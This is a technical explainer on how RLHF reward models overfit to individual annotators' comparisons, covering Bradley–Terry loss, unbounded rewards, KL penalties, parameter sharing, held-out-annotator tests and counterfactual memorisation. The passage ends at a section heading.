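# Regularising reward models against overfitting to individual annotators' comparisons in RLHF

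## How a reward model is trained from annotators' comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its responses. Developers use it for qualities that nobody has managed to write down as a rule, such as tone, clarity or tact. An annotator reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers gather thousands of these choices, called comparisons, and train a second network, the reward model, on them. The reward model gives a single score to any prompt and response. The developers then train the language model, now called the policy, to produce responses with high scores. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) divides the process into three steps: training a model that can follow instructions, collecting preference data for a reward model, and optimising the first model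 against the second.

In many datasets, only one annotator judges each pair. The reward model can therefore overfit, which means it learns peculiarities of the training comparisons that do not hold for new responses, prompts or annotators. Regularisation is any change to the data, loss, model or training that limits how closely the reward model fits its comparisons.

### One comparison, from prompt to policy

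Suppose a user writes that they are panicking about a presentation tomorrow. Lambert illustrates differences of style with two possible replies. One bluntly tells the user to practise the slides, sleep and stop overthinking. The other calls the reaction normal and suggests a single practice run. An annotator sees both and picks the warmer one.

The interface may also ask how much better the preferred response is. Some interfaces use a five-point scale with a tie in the middle, while Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale with no tie. Most of this detail is discarded, because almost everyone trains only on which response was preferred, according to Lambert's course slides, *Lecture 8*. That record is also only relative, so it would look the same if both responses were poor.

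To get from wins and losses to numbers, developers assume the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Each response has a hidden positive strength, and the chance that response A beats response B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two. If the strength is written as e^r, where r is the reward, the formula becomes

P(A beats B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a probability. The difference r(A) − r(B) is the margin. A margin of 0 means even odds, a margin of 1 means that A wins 73% of the time, and a margin of 4 means 98%. Adding the same constant to every reward changes none of these probabilities, so a reward of 3 has no meaning on its own.

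Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices probable. The loss for each comparison is −log σ(margin), where the margin is the winner's reward minus the loser's. The loss is 0.69 when the two rewards are equal, 0.31 at a margin of 1 and 0.02 at a margin of 4. Its slope has size 1 − σ(margin), which is the probability the model still assigns to the choice the annotator did not make. The slope shrinks as the margin grows but never reaches zero, so widening the margin always lowers the loss for that comparison, which can drive rewards to infinity. The rewards that minimise the total loss, with no penalty or prior added, are the maximum likelihood estimate.

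Developers usually build a reward model by attaching a small linear layer to a language model. The layer converts the network's internal representation at the end of the text into one score. All responses share the same parameters, so a training step on the presentation replies also shifts the scores of other sympathetic replies, to other prompts, that no annotator has read. This sharing makes the method useful, but it also lets one odd judgement affect the scores of other responses. Lambert reports that the most common practice is to go through the comparisons only once, to avoid overfitting.

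The last step trains the policy. In the notation of Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey of how RLHF combines people's preferences, the policy π should maximise

average reward − (1/β) × KL(π ‖ π₀).

Here π₀ is the model training started from, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new distribution of responses has moved from the old one. The second term is the KL penalty, which is weak when β is large. If training could find the exact optimum, each response's probability would be proportional to π₀(response) × e^(β × reward).

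Because a response's probability depends exponentially on its reward, small differences in reward can have large effects. If two responses start out equally likely and differ in reward by 1, the higher-scored one ends up 2.7 times as likely as the other with β = 1, and about 150 times as likely with β = 5. Errors in the reward have the same effect. At β = 5, a reward that is too high by 3 multiplies a response's odds against a correctly scored one by more than three million, enough to make a one-in-a-million response common. Halpern and colleagues make the general point that errors that look minor in the reward model can grow large once a policy is optimised against it. Overoptimisation occurs when further training raises the learned reward while true quality falls.

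### What the comparisons leave out

Halpern and colleagues name three directions in which a reward model has to generalise: from the responses that annotators evaluated to other responses, from the selected prompts to other prompts, and from the sampled annotators to a wider population. A model can succeed in one direction and fail in another. For example, it might score new responses to old prompts just as its forty annotators would, but fail to reflect the preferences of the wider population.

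*Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) contrasts RLHF with elections. Voting theory commonly assumes a fixed list of candidates and voters who rank all of them. In RLHF, each annotator sees a small part of an unlimited set of responses, and each response reaches only a few annotators. The reward model must still be able to score any response, including those no annotator has seen.

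The policy also writes new responses throughout its training, so a reward model's average accuracy on a fixed test set can be a poor guide to how well it scores them. Training raises the probability of any response with a high score, including those scored high by mistake. The responses being scored therefore drift away from those the annotators compared and towards the reward model's errors. Developers try to limit this gap by collecting comparisons of responses from a recent version of the policy, which helps until the policy changes again. Lambert cites the 14 stages of data collection behind Meta's Llama 2 as an example.

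### How many people judge each pair

Published datasets vary widely in how many annotators judge each prompt or pair of responses. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) compares its Community Alignment dataset with HH, which Anthropic released in 2022, and PRISM, which drew on 1,500 people. Both of these earlier datasets have one annotator per prompt. MultiPref has four judgements on each pair, two from people with a graduate degree in the relevant field and two from ordinary crowdworkers. *ResponseRank* (2025) trains reward models on MultiPref but uses only one of the four judgements, drawn at random "to simulate typical RLHF data collection". *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) required three to five annotators for every pair.

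| Dataset | Pairs or comparisons | Annotators | Judgements on each | Judgements per annotator | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH | 169,352 | 115 | 1 | about 1,470 (mean) | Zhang and colleagues |
| PRISM | 27,172 | 1,500 | 1 | 19 (median) | Zhang and colleagues |
| Community Alignment | 233,319 | 3,603 | 10 or more on 2,582 prompts | 67 (median) | Zhang and colleagues |
| MultiPref | 10,461 | 227 | 4 | about 184 (mean) | *ResponseRank* |
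| HelpSteer3-Preference | 40,476 | over 6,400 | 3–5, of which 3 kept | about 19 kept (mean) | Wang and colleagues |

The means in the table come from simple division. The spread around them is unknown, and a few people may have done most of the work. HH also does not record which annotator made which choice, so nobody can look for an individual's habits in the published data.

The number of comparisons can overstate how much judgement went into them, because developers often convert a ranking of several responses into pairs. When an annotator picks the best of four responses, that single choice produces three comparisons, and a lapse in attention affects all three.

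### How often annotators agree

Agreement figures from different datasets are hard to compare, partly because researchers use different measures. The simplest is the share of pairs on which two people choose the same response, which would be 50% on average if both chose at random. *TaP* (2025), which describes a method for generating preference data automatically, reports close to 80% agreement among human annotators on 300 randomly selected samples.

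Other teams use Cohen's kappa, which is 1 when annotators always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as chance would produce. Its quadratically weighted form gives more weight to disagreements between opposite ends of the scale than to those between neighbouring points. On this measure, *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports low values of 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2, an earlier dataset in the same series as HelpSteer3-Preference. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, report 0.890 for HelpSteer3-Preference, which looks like near unanimity.

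Much of that contrast comes from selection. Wang and colleagues kept the three annotations of each pair that agreed most closely, and dropped the pair if those three lay more than two points apart. They also credit strict recruitment and quality control, which probably helped. But if five annotators choose between two responses at random, at least three will still agree. A graded scale weakens this effect without removing it. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), kappa was 0.843 after the same two filters and 0.878 once the team also left out ties. Similarly, kappa for the helpfulness ratings in *HelpSteer2* (2024) rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after the team removed outlying annotations and annotators who often disagreed with others. These high figures describe agreement in the data that remained, so they are a poor estimate of how often two people would agree on a new pair.

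Instructions also affect how often annotators disagree. For *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a test set of responses to questions about images, researchers rewrote the guidance to make annotators look for omissions and concentrate on major errors. The rate at which annotators agreed on comparisons rose from 0.63 to 0.75. For *Cheems* (2025), a Chinese test set, two annotators judged each prompt independently and then discussed any discrepancy until they reached consensus, relying on written guidelines rather than personal judgement. So some disagreement reflects an unclear task, and a developer can reduce it by deciding in advance what makes one response better than another.

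### Chance error and stable taste

Annotators can still disagree when instructions are clear. This disagreement has at least two sources, which behave very differently as data accumulates. One is chance variation in a single judgement, as when the same person, shown the same pair on another day, picks the other response. The other is stable taste, as when a person favours short answers in every comparison where length differs.

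Only repeated judgements by the same person can isolate how much of an annotator's choice is due to chance, and few datasets contain any. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days, with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 cases (68%). They did so in 74% of cases where they had first called it "much better" and 59% where they had called it "slightly better". The researchers had picked pairs with substantial differences, so near-identical responses do not explain the changes of mind.

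If a person picks their usual favourite with probability p on each occasion, independently, their two answers match with probability p² + (1 − p)². A match rate of 68% gives p = 0.8, so one recorded comparison in five would go against the annotator's own usual preference. This estimate is rough because it comes from only ten people and treats all pairs as equally hard. It also treats every change as a full reversal, although some participants may have switched to "about the same".

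The broadest evidence here for differences in taste is a survey by Zhang and colleagues of 15,000 people in five countries. Each participant saw 20 everyday prompts and chose among four responses to each, most of them written to express different values. The researchers averaged each person's choices along two dimensions of values and found that people varied widely on both within every country. Part of that variation must be chance, since each average rests on only a handful of prompts, but chance is a poor explanation for some choices. In an invented example, separate from the survey, Zhang and colleagues describe a user struggling with a loss, where a reply might draw on religious faith or stay secular. Few people would attribute a believer's preference for the religious reply to inattention.

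Averaging works on the two in different ways. Suppose a developer wants to know how much a population favours one kind of response over another, and collects k judgements from each of m annotators. Let T be the variance of taste between people and C the variance of chance error in one judgement. The variance of the average is then

T/m + C/(m × k).

Collecting a hundred judgements from one person divides the chance term by a hundred but does not change T, while collecting one judgement from each of a hundred people reduces both terms.

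The Bradley–Terry loss does not distinguish disagreement between annotators from inconsistency in each annotator's choices. As Halpern and colleagues note, the standard method treats annotators as interchangeable and their conflicts as noise around a shared truth. If 70% of the recorded choices on a pair favour A, every annotator might pick A seven times in ten, or 70% of annotators might always pick A while the rest always pick B. With one judgement per annotator, both cases produce the same records and the same fitted reward margin, about 0.85.

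Chance errors favour no particular kind of response, so they tend to cancel over many pairs, provided the reward model does not fit each one separately. An annotator's taste does not cancel, because it favours the same kind of response every time. In a dataset like HH, with nearly 1,500 comparisons per person on average, a reward model can learn an annotator's fondness for short answers as if short answers were better. It would still do well on new comparisons by the same people, so only a test on held-out annotators, whose comparisons played no part in training, could reveal the error.

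## How one comparison can produce an extreme reward

A single comparison can be enough to give a response an extreme reward, whereas biasing a reward model towards one annotator's taste takes many. The reason is easiest to see if the reward model is just a table with a separate score for every response. Real reward models are networks in which responses share parameters, and the last part of this section covers what that changes.

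### The loss after a single win

Suppose a response appears in only one comparison and wins it. Increasing its reward margin d over the losing response always lowers the loss, log(1 + e^(−d)), so no finite margin minimises the loss.

A loss in the record changes this. If the response wins k times and loses m times against the same opponent, the total is

k × log(1 + e^(−d)) + m × log(1 + e^d),

and the slope is zero at d = log(k/m). Nine wins and one loss give a margin of 2.2. One win and no losses leave a zero in the denominator, and the margin has nowhere to settle.

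Gradient descent approaches infinity slowly. Suppose it adjusts the margin directly, starting from zero. Each step adds the step size multiplied by the size of the slope, 1/(1 + e^d), so the steps shrink as the margin grows. Treating the steps as continuous gives

d + e^d = 1 + s,

where s is the training time, meaning the number of steps multiplied by the step size. Once s is large, d is close to log s. The margin reaches about 2.2 at s = 10, 4.6 at s = 100 and 6.9 at s = 1,000. Every tenfold increase in training adds another 2.3, with no ceiling.

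### When the estimates are finite

Similarly, a whole set of comparisons gives a unique, finite maximum likelihood estimate if and only if each group has won at least once against the other, however the responses are divided into two groups. Zermelo proved this in 1929 and Ford in 1957, as *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) recounts. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) gives an equivalent condition, that a chain of wins must lead from every response to every other.

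The condition is necessary because, if group A has beaten group B and never lost to it, adding a larger constant to every reward in A always lowers the loss. The shift widens every margin between the groups and leaves the margins within each group unchanged. If the two groups never met, the shift doesn't affect the loss, so the data don't determine the gap between them. The simplest violation is a single undefeated player, whose estimate diverges to infinity, as *Neural Bradley-Terry Rating* (2023) points out.

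Preference data for RLHF usually violate the condition about as badly as possible. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) note in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that N responses typically come with only N/2 comparisons. Each response is then compared only with the other in its pair, so one has never lost and the other has never won. Determining N separate scores would take at least on the order of N log N random comparisons. Separate scores work well for a public chatbot leaderboard that Sun and colleagues give as a contrast. Its 130 language models had been compared more than 1.7 million times, with an average of over 26,000 comparisons per model.

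More judgements make infinite estimates rarer but don't rule them out. If 80% of annotators would choose the same response from a pair, three independent annotators will still be unanimous 52% of the time, five 33% and ten 11%. Converting rankings into pairs doesn't help much either, because the top response still wins all of its comparisons.

### A thousand comparisons and one

In *Iterative Data Smoothing*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024) study the problem in a simplified version of RLHF with a few fixed options, each with its own independently fitted score. Their smallest example has three options with true rewards of 1, 0 and 0, so option 1 beats either of the others 73% of the time. The dataset contains a thousand comparisons of options 1 and 2, but only one of options 1 and 3.

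The thousand comparisons between options 1 and 2 determine their margin well. Option 1 wins about 731 of them, which gives an estimate of log(731/269) = 1.0 with a standard error of about 0.07. Option 3's estimated reward depends on a single comparison with option 1. Option 1 wins it with probability 0.73, and the maximum likelihood estimate then puts option 3 infinitely far below option 1. This order is right, but the model assigns zero probability to a result that should happen 27% of the time. If option 3 wins instead, the estimate puts it infinitely far above option 1. The other thousand comparisons cannot correct either estimate, because they constrain only the margin between options 1 and 2.

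Theorem 2.2 in the same paper generalises the example. For any number of comparisons n above 500, there is a three-option problem in which, with probability at least 0.09, the maximum likelihood estimate has an arbitrarily higher expected loss on new comparisons than the true rewards. Each comparison is between options 1 and 3 with probability 1/n, and otherwise between options 1 and 2. The chance that exactly one comparison involves option 3 is (1 − 1/n)^(n−1), which is at least 0.36. Option 3 wins that comparison with probability at least 0.26, so both happen with probability at least 0.09.

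That bound is conservative because it ignores datasets in which option 3 wins two or three comparisons and loses none. The number of comparisons involving option 3 is close to a Poisson variable with mean 1, so option 3 wins at least one comparison and loses none in about 11% of datasets. It loses every comparison in 40% and is never compared in 37%. Its estimate is finite in the remaining 12%. Zhu and colleagues add that the probability of failure approaches 1 as the number of options grows. With 20 such rarely compared options, at least one would receive an infinite advantage in about 91% of datasets.

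The theorem's conditions limit what it implies for a real reward model. Scores must be free and unbounded, and training must minimise the loss completely, which no finite training run can do. The construction also makes option 3 rarer as the dataset grows. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the maximum likelihood estimate converges to the true rewards if the frequency of each comparison stays fixed. They defend the shrinking frequency as a way to imitate problems where the number of quantities to estimate is comparable to the number of samples. That seems a fair description of RLHF, where most new comparisons involve two new responses.

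Average test loss may barely reflect this error. In the example, suppose training stops when the model wrongly rates option 3 above option 1 by a margin of 10. Only about one new comparison in a thousand involves option 3, so the expected loss rises from 0.58 to 0.59, a change a developer could easily overlook.

Option 3's win need not be a mistake either. Sun and colleagues derive the Bradley–Terry model from annotators whose choices are deterministic. Each annotator adds a personal bias to the true reward of each response and picks the higher total, and the randomness comes from which annotator judges the pair. On this reading, the single win reflects the real preference of someone in a 27% minority, but the reward model turns it into an infinite preference shared by everyone. However, the derivation assumes a new draw of bias for every comparison, and this assumption fails when one annotator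 judges hundreds of pairs with the same taste. Zhu and colleagues attribute overfitting to the variance of preference data, but say bias may also contribute.

### From an extreme reward to a changed policy

An extreme reward would matter little if developers only used reward models to rank a fixed list. The damage comes from the policy, because a response's odds at the optimum grow exponentially with its reward. Suppose one response has probability p under the starting model and a reward advantage of a over all the others, which share the same reward. Its new probability is

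p × e^(βa) / (p × e^(βa) + 1 − p).

The table applies this to a response that the starting model produces once in 10,000 attempts, with β = 1. It also shows two ways the response can reach each advantage when its score is unconstrained. The reward model can fit a mixed record of wins and losses exactly, or it can train for long enough on a single win.

| Reward advantage | Wins for each loss that would justify it | Training time needed after a single win | Share of the policy's responses |
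|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 9 | about 10 | 0.09% |
| 4.6 | 99 | about 100 | 1.0% |
| 6.9 | 992 | about 1,000 | 9.0% |
| 10 | about 22,000 | about 22,000 | 69% |

A response that annotators preferred nine times in ten thus remains rare, while a response that one annotator preferred once can come to make up most of the policy's output if training continues for long enough. If the second response's true reward is 1 lower than that of the alternatives, then in the last row the average learned reward rises by about 6.9 while the average true reward falls by about 0.7, which is a small example of overoptimisation.

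Rewards that are too low do much less harm. If the reward for the same response is too low by 10, the policy stops producing a response it rarely produced anyway. Optimisation therefore favours responses whose rewards are too high, so a reward model can still badly distort the policy even if it makes equally many errors in both directions.

With a weaker KL penalty, at β = 5, an advantage of only 2.2 gives the one-in-10,000 response 86% of the output. Without the penalty, the policy always picks the highest-scored option. Zhu and colleagues show that, in the construction behind Theorem 2.2, this policy has at least a 0.09 probability of picking an option with a true reward of 0 when the best option has a true reward of 1.

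They also simulated the problem with 60 comparisons spread unevenly over 10 or 20 options. As they continued training the maximum likelihood scores, loss on the full set of pairs began to rise, and policies optimised against those scores earned less true reward as the penalty weakened. Their remedy, which gradually replaces recorded choices with soft labels, avoided both problems. The simulation is weak evidence because it used a single random seed, and the outcome depends strongly on which comparisons are sampled.

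### Why a KL penalty cannot contain an infinite reward

It might seem that a developer could always cancel an extreme reward with a stronger KL penalty. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, argue that this fails when the reward is infinite. Take two responses, y and y′, where every recorded comparison favours y. The policy's optimum satisfies

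π(y′)/π(y) = π₀(y′)/π₀(y) × e^(−βd).

As the margin d goes to infinity, the right-hand side goes to zero for every positive β, so the policy never produces y′, however strong the penalty. This can happen even when the true preference is far from unanimous. Azar and colleagues give the example of a pair where 80% of people prefer y. In a small sample, the observed share can easily be 100%, and with one comparison it must be 100% or 0%.

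Moving all of the policy's probability to a response that starts at probability p produces a KL divergence of log(1/p). For a one-in-10,000 response this is 9.2, so the KL penalty is at most 9.2/β. Because the reward has no upper limit, it can exceed this penalty.

A strong enough KL penalty can contain a large but finite reward. To keep a response with an advantage of 100 below half of the output, β has to be less than 0.092. But a genuine advantage of 1 then raises a response's odds by only about 10%, so the policy learns very little from the accurate part of the reward model. The penalty applies to every response and cannot target only the rewards based on little evidence.

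Azar and colleagues attribute the difficulty to how the Bradley–Terry model converts preferences into rewards. The reward margin is the logarithm of the odds of winning, which has no upper limit. Raising the chance of winning from 50% to 73% adds about 1 to the margin, as does raising it from 99% to 99.6%. Their alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), maximises the probability of winning itself, so no response can have an advantage greater than 1. With β = 1, the one-in-10,000 response could reach at most 2.7 in 10,000. They demonstrated IPO on small problems with a handful of options, so the experiments support the derivation more than they show how IPO performs on language models.

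Infinite rewards do not occur in practice, as Azar and colleagues acknowledge, because reward models underfit their comparisons, partly as a result of regularisation. Azar and colleagues regard this underfitting as essential to keeping the policy close to its starting point. They argue that direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, is more vulnerable to overfitting because it loses this protection. On this argument, training in standard RLHF still pushes rewards towards extremes, and the harm depends on how far they have moved when training stops.

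### Free scores and shared parameters

Reward models compute scores from features, so they can rate new responses, which a table with a separate score for each response cannot do. Sun and colleagues trace the idea of computing scores from features to a 1973 extension of the Bradley–Terry model. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, training is ordinary logistic regression on the winner's features minus the loser's.

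Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, work out how one comparison then affects a response that nobody has compared. They treat the language model's internal representations as fixed and train only the final linear layer. Write h for the representation of the new response, and h₊ and h₋ for those of the winner and loser. One training step changes the new response's reward by

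step size × (1 − σ(margin)) × ⟨h, h₊ − h₋⟩.

The angle brackets denote an inner product, which multiplies matching entries and adds the results. The reward rises if the new response is more similar to the winner than to the loser by this measure.

In an invented example, the representation of a response has two features, sympathy and ending on a rhyme. The winner has both, so its representation is (1, 1), while the loser is sympathetic but does not rhyme, which gives (1, 0). The difference is (0, 1), so the training step raises the reward of every response that ends on a rhyme, whatever the prompt.

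The other comparisons determine whether the weight on rhyming stays large. If rhymes appear in many of them and usually lose, those comparisons push the weight back down, and sharing parameters has reduced the error. If no other comparison distinguishes a rhyming response from one without a rhyme, the weight grows without limit, just as a free score would, and sharing has extended the error from one response to a whole class. The policy also finds a class more easily than a single response. If the starting model ends one response in 100 on a rhyme, then at β = 1 an advantage of 4.6 is enough to give rhyming responses half of the output, whereas a single one-in-10,000 response would need 9.2 to reach the same share.

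The same finiteness condition applies here, with features in place of individual responses. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* connects Ford's condition to separation in logistic regression. In quasi-complete separation, the partial form, some fitted probabilities go to 0 or 1 even though the remaining data conflict and have finite estimates. A single comparison can cause this if it contains a feature that varies in no other comparison.

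Separation is complete when some set of weights predicts every training comparison correctly. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that gradient descent on the logistic loss then drives every training margin to infinity. After t steps the weights are

w(t) = ŵ × log t + a remainder that grows far more slowly.

Here ŵ is the smallest weight vector that gives every training comparison a margin of at least 1. The training loss falls roughly as 1/t. A single free score grows with the same logarithm, but here the logarithm also multiplies the margins of pairs that no annotator has judged. If ŵ ranks a new pair wrongly by 0.5, the wrong margin is about 4.6 after 10,000 steps, ignoring the remainder.

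Ranking accuracy does not measure this growth. Multiplying every weight by ten leaves the order of all responses unchanged, which is why *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats the direction of the weights as meaningful and their size as incidental. Ignoring size is reasonable for a classifier, but in RLHF the size changes the policy. If all rewards grow in proportion, a developer can compensate by lowering β. Rescaling does not help when the weight on one rare feature grows and the others do not, because any β small enough to control that feature also weakens the influence of everything the reward model learned from ample data.

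Whether sharing parameters helps with new responses also depends on how the model computes its score. Razin and colleagues compare the usual reward model, which uses a linear layer, to an implicit one, which scores a response by how much more probable it is under the trained language model than under the original. Their Theorem 2 covers a simplified case in which training responses are one token (a word or part of a word) long, representations are fixed and both kinds of model can rank every training comparison correctly. Gradient descent drives the training loss of both to zero, but the implicit model's accuracy on pairs of tokens absent from training stays at 50% throughout. The usual model eventually ranks correctly every new pair that the limiting direction ŵ ranks correctly, so its success depends on how well the representations capture meaning.

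An experiment with full sentences gave the same contrast. The researchers wrote four responses agreeing with a statement and four disagreeing, trained both kinds of reward model, built from four small language models, to score agreement higher, and tested them on paraphrases. The usual reward models ranked all the paraphrases correctly, while the implicit ones ranked about 2% correctly. On ordinary chat data, the usual reward models also did better on paraphrased and translated responses, though they too lost accuracy.

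These tests suggest that a reward model can very effectively apply what it has learned to new wording. It would do the same with what it learned from a mistaken or unusual judgement. The tests measure ranking, so they do not show how large the rewards of unseen responses become.

Sharing parameters can even reverse a preference on which everyone agrees. With free scores, the fitted reward always respects a unanimous comparison. Halpern and colleagues describe a theorem by Ge and co-authors showing that this guarantee fails when the reward is a weighted sum of features. Suppose the only feature is length, and every annotator prefers a 1,000-word answer to answers of 100 and 110 words, and the 100-word answer to the 110-word one. The two comparisons with the long answer involve far larger differences in length, so they dominate the loss and the fitted weight on length is positive. The model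 then scores the 110-word answer above the 100-word one, which every annotator preferred. The theorem shows that such cases exist for a broad family of losses, but gives no estimate of how common they are.

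## What reward models memorise about individual annotators

The derivations so far show how a single comparison could affect a reward model. To find out whether real reward models retain individual judgements, researchers have tested them on people who were absent from training, and have retrained them with and without particular people's comparisons.

### Recognising who wrote an example

*Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) fine-tuned BERT, a strong language model at the time, on three datasets used to test language understanding. Crowdworkers wrote the examples themselves, so a model could learn each person's writing style as well as their judgement.

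The researchers first gave the model the identity of each example's writer. Accuracy rose from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, and from 82.9% to 84.5% on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. It also rose from 53.6% to 55.3% on CommonsenseQA, though that gain could be chance (p = 0.12). They then trained BERT to identify the five most prolific writers from the text alone. On CommonsenseQA its F1 score, which reaches 1 for perfect identification, was between 0.76 and 0.91 for these writers. On MNLI it was below 0.5.

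Finally, they tested the model on writers whose examples were not in the training set. On OpenBookQA, accuracy on groups of five new writers was 12 to 23 points lower than on random test sets of the same size. In the other two datasets, accuracy fell for only about half of the groups. The new writers might have written harder questions, so they also moved 10% to 30% of a prolific writer's examples into the training set and tested on the rest. Accuracy rose by 10 to 20 points on OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA but hardly changed on MNLI, which is far larger and depends less on a few writers.

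In some preference datasets, annotators write the prompts as well as compare the responses. Writing a prompt reveals much more about a person than picking the better of two responses, so a reward model could, in principle, recognise an annotator's writing and score responses by that annotator's preferences.

### Testing on annotators left out of training

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, reports a test of how well reward models predict the preferences of annotators they weren't trained on. The researchers divided their annotators into five groups with roughly equal amounts of data, trained a 6-billion-parameter reward model on four groups and tested it on the fifth, rotating through all five. Accuracy was 72.4 ± 0.4% on comparisons by annotators from the training groups and 69.6 ± 0.9% on comparisons by held-out annotators.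 The paper's appendix swaps the two figures, probably by mistake, since a model is unlikely to predict held-out annotators' preferences better than those of the annotators it was trained on.

*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) cites an agreement rate of 72.6% among OpenAI's training annotators. At that rate, the best possible reward model that ignores who is judging would predict between 73% and 84% of individual choices. The lower figure applies if annotators are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, and the higher one if every pair is equally contested. A reward model can therefore reach 72.4% accuracy without any information about individual annotators.

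The held-out annotators also resembled the others by design. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) notes that OpenAI tended to reject applicants who agreed with its researchers less than 75% of the time. The test therefore measures how well the reward model transfers to other people who passed the same screening, which is easier than transferring to the public.

Average accuracy can also stay high when a reward model has learned one annotator's taste. If that taste decides the model's choice on 10% of pairs, and accuracy on those pairs falls from 80% to 50% for everyone else, their average accuracy falls by only 3 points. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), the correct answers depend on each user's stated needs, yet leading reward models choose correctly 70–75% of the time without any information about the user. A judge given each user's criteria scored about 98–99%. Models can get many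 of the answers right from general preferences alone because much of what individuals want, such as a clear structure, is what most people want.

In a newer test, a method for adapting a reward model improved accuracy almost as much for unfamiliar annotators as for familiar ones. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) learned new weights on the internal representations of an 8-billion-parameter reward model. Each annotator's reward combined a set of weights common to everyone with a personal adjustment. In one experiment, they learned the common weights from 140 annotators in the Community Alignment dataset and tested them on 60 others. Accuracy was 66.6%, compared with 63.8% for the original reward model. The gain, 2.9 points before rounding, nearly matched the 3.0-point gain on new comparisons by familiar annotators.

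Learning a personal adjustment for each new person didn't help: accuracy fell to 65.4% with five comparisons per person and was still only 66.1% with fifty. The researchers found no reliable benefit on PRISM either. When they planted strong artificial tastes in the PRISM data, the method recovered them and raised accuracy from 54% to 83%. They acknowledge that real tastes may be weaker or take a form that a weighted sum of fixed features cannot capture.

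Holding out annotators also misses any shortcut present throughout the dataset. Eldagla and colleagues found an example in the released code for *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), an earlier method for learning a new user's preferences from a few comparisons. The code formatted the preferred response as ordinary prose but the rejected one as a list with brackets and quotation marks. A model could therefore identify the preferred response by its punctuation, even for people it had never encountered. After Eldagla and colleagues corrected the formatting, accuracy on held-out data fell from about 98% to 59%.

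### Counterfactual memorisation

Research in this area uses "memorise" in more than one sense. *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion* (2024) found that a policy was unlikely to memorise the data used to train its reward model, but counted only near-copies of text as memorisation. A reward model can retain which response won a comparison even if no text from either response can be extracted.

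Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, measured this second kind of memorisation directly. They adapted a measure from earlier work on language models and machine translation called counterfactual memorisation. For each pair of responses, it is

average P(recorded choice), pair in training − average P(recorded choice), pair held out.

P is the probability that the reward model assigns to the annotator's choice. If P averages 0.95 when the pair is in the training data and 0.60 when it is held out, counterfactual memorisation is 0.35. A value near zero means that including the pair made little difference, either because the model could predict the choice without it or because the model failed to fit the pair.

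Verhoeven and colleagues held out whole annotators instead of single pairs, because a model might otherwise predict a missing choice from the same person's other choices. Their measure therefore combines two effects. Let A be the probability of the recorded choice when the pair is in training, B the probability when only that pair is missing, and C the probability when all of that annotator's comparisons are missing. Then

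A − C = (A − B) + (B − C).

The difference A − B measures how much the model retained from the pair itself, and B − C measures how much it learned about the annotator from their other comparisons. Verhoeven and colleagues measured only their sum, A − C.

Other results roughly indicate the size of the two parts, though they use accuracy instead of probability. The InstructGPT test found a gap of 2.8 points between familiar and held-out annotators, which corresponds to B − C. Eldagla and colleagues report that the corrected version of LoRe reached 99.5% accuracy on training comparisons and 61% on new comparisons by the same people, a gap of about 38 points that corresponds to A − B. Their own method, which penalises large weights, scored 72.5% on training comparisons and 67% on new ones. The models and datasets differ too much for these figures to be added together, but they suggest that reward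 models memorise pairs far more than people.

### Two datasets and 25 training runs

In both datasets that Verhoeven and colleagues used, the annotators held conversations with language models and judged the responses to their own prompts. PRISM has about 1,400 annotators, who chose their own topics, although the organisers asked for some conversations to be about values or controversial subjects. In the first turn, an annotator saw up to four responses from a pool of 21 language models and scored each from 1 to 100. The model that wrote the highest-scoring response then wrote both responses in every later turn. The scores give 57,900 pairs of responses, each with a stated preference margin, which is the difference between the annotator's two scores.

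For Community Alignment, the researchers used an English-language subset with about 770 annotators in India and the United States. One language model wrote four responses to each prompt, sampled so that their positions varied, and the annotator picked the best. Each choice yields three pairs, 137,000 in total. The dataset doesn't record how strongly annotators preferred their choice or how they would have ranked the other three. About 2% of the time, the organisers supplied the opening prompt so that several people would judge the same responses.

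The researchers trained 25 reward models on each dataset. A different set of annotators was left out of each model's training data, so every comparison was used to train 20 models and held out from five. Each model had 1 billion parameters, but training changed only small added matrices with about 2% as many parameters. The researchers made three passes through the comparisons, although held-out accuracy was highest after one. By the third pass, it had fallen from 65% to 63% on PRISM and from 72% to 69% on Community Alignment.

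The training loss dropped sharply at the start of each new pass over the data. This is a sign of memorisation, because the models had retained something specific about comparisons they had been trained on only once.

### Which pairs the models memorised

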